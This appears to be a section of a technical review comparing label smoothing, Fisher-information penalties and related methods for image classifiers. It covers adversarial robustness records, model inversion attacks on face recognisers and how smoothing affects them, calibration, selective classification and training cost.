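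### Robust accuracy at the frontier

The best networks are much more robust than those in the table. *MeanSparse* (Amini, Teymoorianfard and colleagues, 2024) reported AutoAttack accuracies of 75.28 per cent on CIFAR-10, 44.78 per cent on CIFAR-100 and 62.12 per cent on ImageNet, which were still the records at the start of 2025. The ImageNet figure is for perturbations of up to 4/255 instead of 8/255. The CIFAR-10 network also classifies about 94 per cent of clean images correctly, so a very large network with enough training data can avoid most of the usual loss of clean accuracy on that data set.

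*MeanSparse* modifies adversarially trained networks by suppressing small deviations of their internal features from the average. It improved on the previous records by 1.5 to 2.6 points. Most of the robustness therefore comes from the earlier training, and the recipe for that training shows whether it included Fisher penalties.

*Better Diffusion Models Further Improve Adversarial Training* (Wang, Pang and colleagues, 2023) set the previous CIFAR-100 record using the TRADES loss and many generated images. Its CIFAR-10 recipe also included mild label smoothing. For small changes to the input, the KL term in TRADES acts like a penalty on λ_max(G), so leading models do use something related to the Fisher penalties. The recipe has no term for the output Fisher information, the input trace or the Fisher–Rao distance. The 2026 eigenvector method of Wei and colleagues is not directly comparable,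 because they tested it on a much smaller network and with an l2 limit.

### Label smoothing and model inversion

In a model inversion attack, someone with access to a trained classifier tries to find out what its classes look like. If the classifier recognises faces, each class is a person. The attacker takes an image generator trained on other faces and adjusts the generator's input until the classifier assigns the generated face to the target person with high confidence. The result is a new image with that person's features, not a copy of a training photograph.

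Struppek, Hintersdorf and Kersting (2023), in *Be Careful What You Smooth For*, tested how label smoothing affects such attacks. They trained ResNet-152 networks on FaceScrub, which has 530 people, and on the 1,000 people with the most photographs in CelebA. They generated 50 faces per person and counted how many a separate classifier recognised as that person. The calibration error in the table measures the typical gap between confidence and accuracy.

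| α | FaceScrub: test accuracy | Attack success | Calibration error | CelebA: test accuracy | Attack success | Calibration error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 97.4% | 95.2% | 0.19 | 95.1% | 92.9% | 0.45 |
| 0 | 94.9% | 94.3% | 0.06 | 87.1% | 81.8% | 0.09 |
| −0.05 | 91.5% | 14.3% | 0.15 | 83.6% | 26.4% | 0.22 |

Ordinary smoothing raised the attack's success rate by 11 percentage points on CelebA. On FaceScrub, where success was already near its ceiling, the generated faces scored closer to the real ones on a separate measure of facial similarity. The effect was larger with few photographs. With ten per person, smoothing raised the attack's success rate from 42.6 to 60.4 per cent on FaceScrub and from 36.3 to 60.4 per cent on CelebA.

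A small example with three classes of points in the plane suggests why. Struppek and colleagues started from a point in one class and moved it until the network was 95 per cent confident that it belonged to another. Without smoothing, the point ended up 3.23 units from the nearest training point. With smoothing, it ended up 0.65 units away, because the network was highly confident only near its training data. An attacker who searches for high-confidence inputs is therefore led towards that data.

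Part of the effect on faces may come from higher accuracy, since smoothing also made the networks much better at recognising people. To check this, Struppek and colleagues stopped training once test accuracy was close to that of the network with negative smoothing, then attacked 50 people in each data set. On FaceScrub, the attack succeeded slightly less often with smoothing, at 87.2 per cent against 89.7. They attribute this to the smoothed network having trained for only four epochs. On CelebA, the attack succeeded more often with smoothing, at 76.6 per cent against 69.4, but the smoothed network was also 2.8 points more accurate. Their results show that smoothing as normally used increases exposure, but don't fully separate this effect from higher accuracy.

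No one appears to have run this test on the output Fisher penalty. The penalty also discourages high confidence, so it could create the same risk.

### Negative smoothing

A negative α reverses the change to the labels. With ten classes and α = −0.1, the target is 1.09 for the correct class and −0.01 for each other class. These targets are no longer probabilities, but the cross-entropy can still be computed. The loss has no minimum, because widening the gap between the logits always lowers it. In the earlier decomposition, KL(u‖p) gets a negative weight, so negative smoothing pushes the model towards the extreme confidence that the output Fisher penalty discourages. Struppek and colleagues kept training stable by starting without smoothing and introducing the negative value gradually.

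Negative smoothing at α = −0.05 reduced the attack's success by 80 points on FaceScrub and 55 on CelebA, while test accuracy fell by about 3.5 points on each. The lower accuracy was not the main reason for the attack's reduced success. When early stopping was used to compare networks at similar test accuracy on FaceScrub, the attack succeeded 89.7 per cent of the time without smoothing and 14.3 per cent with negative smoothing. Negative smoothing also protected the networks better than two purpose-built defences, MID and BiDO. On FaceScrub, the strongest BiDO setting cut test accuracy to 87.1 per cent and left attack success at 45.4 per cent. A milder setting kept test accuracy at 93.1 per cent, but the attack succeeded 85.6 per cent of the time.

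Most of the protection comes from making the attacker's search harder. When all attacks started from the same generated faces, success was 83.3 per cent on the ordinary network and 17.1 per cent on the one with negative smoothing. On the latter, the gradient kept changing direction from one step to the next. This resembles gradient masking, and several results suggest that the information is still in the network:

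- Replacing the attack's loss with ordinary cross-entropy raised its success on FaceScrub from 14.3 to 23.6 per cent. The right person was among the top five guesses 55.9 per cent of the time, up from 30.9.
- An attack that sees only the predicted class succeeded 48.7 per cent of the time on a smaller CelebA network with negative smoothing, against 49.0 per cent without it.
- Another attack that uses gradients succeeded 72 per cent of the time on that network, against 71 per cent without smoothing, although its images were of much lower quality.
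- For a DenseNet-121 on CelebA, negative smoothing reduced the main attack's success only from 76.5 to 72.7 per cent.

Struppek and colleagues' own figures contradict their further conclusion that negative smoothing makes networks more robust to adversarial examples. On FaceScrub, ten steps of PGD at 8/255 caused errors on only 13.9 per cent of the ResNet-152's images when any wrong prediction counted as a success. When PGD instead tried to make the network predict a randomly chosen person, it succeeded on 98.5 per cent. The chosen person was almost never the right one, so nearly all of these successes were also errors. The network's robust accuracy was therefore no more than about 2 per cent, and the first attack had missed many adversarial examples.

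### Calibration and declining to answer

A classifier is calibrated if about 80 per cent of the predictions it makes with 80 per cent confidence are correct. Struppek and colleagues cite earlier work in which label smoothing improved calibration by correcting overconfidence, but in their own networks it mostly made calibration worse. Smoothing raised the calibration error on both data sets in the table. Across three architectures, it lowered the error in only one of six comparisons, from 0.19 to 0.05 for a DenseNet-121 on FaceScrub.

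The large calibration error on CelebA must come mainly from too little confidence, because a network that is right 95 per cent of the time has little room to be overconfident. Smoothing at α = 0.1 lowers the target confidence to about 0.90, only 5 points below the accuracy, so it explains only a small part of the 0.45 error. The network must have been much less confident on new photographs than on its training images. These data sets have many classes and few images per class, so the result may not carry over to CIFAR-10.

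The output Fisher penalty should cause a similar problem. With μ = 0.02 on MNIST, the ideal confidence is 0.31, although the network is right about 99 per cent of the time. Shen and colleagues do not report calibration. Multiplying all the logits by a constant after training can correct the average confidence without changing any answers. DiGN, by contrast, seems to improve calibration under image corruption. Tsiligkaridis and Tsiligkaridis report a 5.5 per cent improvement over earlier methods when they combined it with more varied distortions.

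A system that passes its least confident predictions to a person needs its wrong answers to have lower confidence than its right ones, which is a different requirement from calibration. *Towards Understanding Why Label Smoothing Degrades Selective Classification and How to Fix It* (Xia, Laurent and colleagues, 2024) found that label smoothing consistently weakened this ordering on large tasks.

Their explanation is that, compared with one-hot training, the gradient under smoothing pushes the correct logit down by α(1 − 1/K) and every other logit up by α/K. Smoothing therefore lowers the top logit when the network's prediction is correct and raises it slightly when the prediction is wrong, so right answers lose more confidence than wrong ones. Xia and colleagues recovered much of the lost performance by normalising the logits after training. No one has tested whether the output Fisher penalty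 damages the ranking of predictions by confidence in the same way.

### Computing time

Label smoothing and the output Fisher penalty need only the probabilities the network already computes, so they add almost nothing to training time. DiGN roughly triples the computation if it uses two noisy copies of each image, and CURE needs two backward passes per update. Computing the input trace exactly takes 100 gradients per image on CIFAR-100, though a random estimate needs far fewer.

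Methods that attack every training image, such as TRADES and FIRE, take the longest to train. Among them, the training schedule can affect training time more than the penalty does. In Picot and colleagues' comparison on CIFAR-10, a method based on stopping before robust accuracy starts to fall took 42 hours and 1 minute, nearly four times as long as FIRE. Its accuracy was almost the same as FIRE's, at 85.64 per cent on clean images and 51.72 per cent under AutoAttack.

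None of these penalties slows down the finished classifier, but some other defences do. For example, Tsiligkaridis and Tsiligkaridis describe random self-ensembles, which average predictions over several noisy copies of each image.
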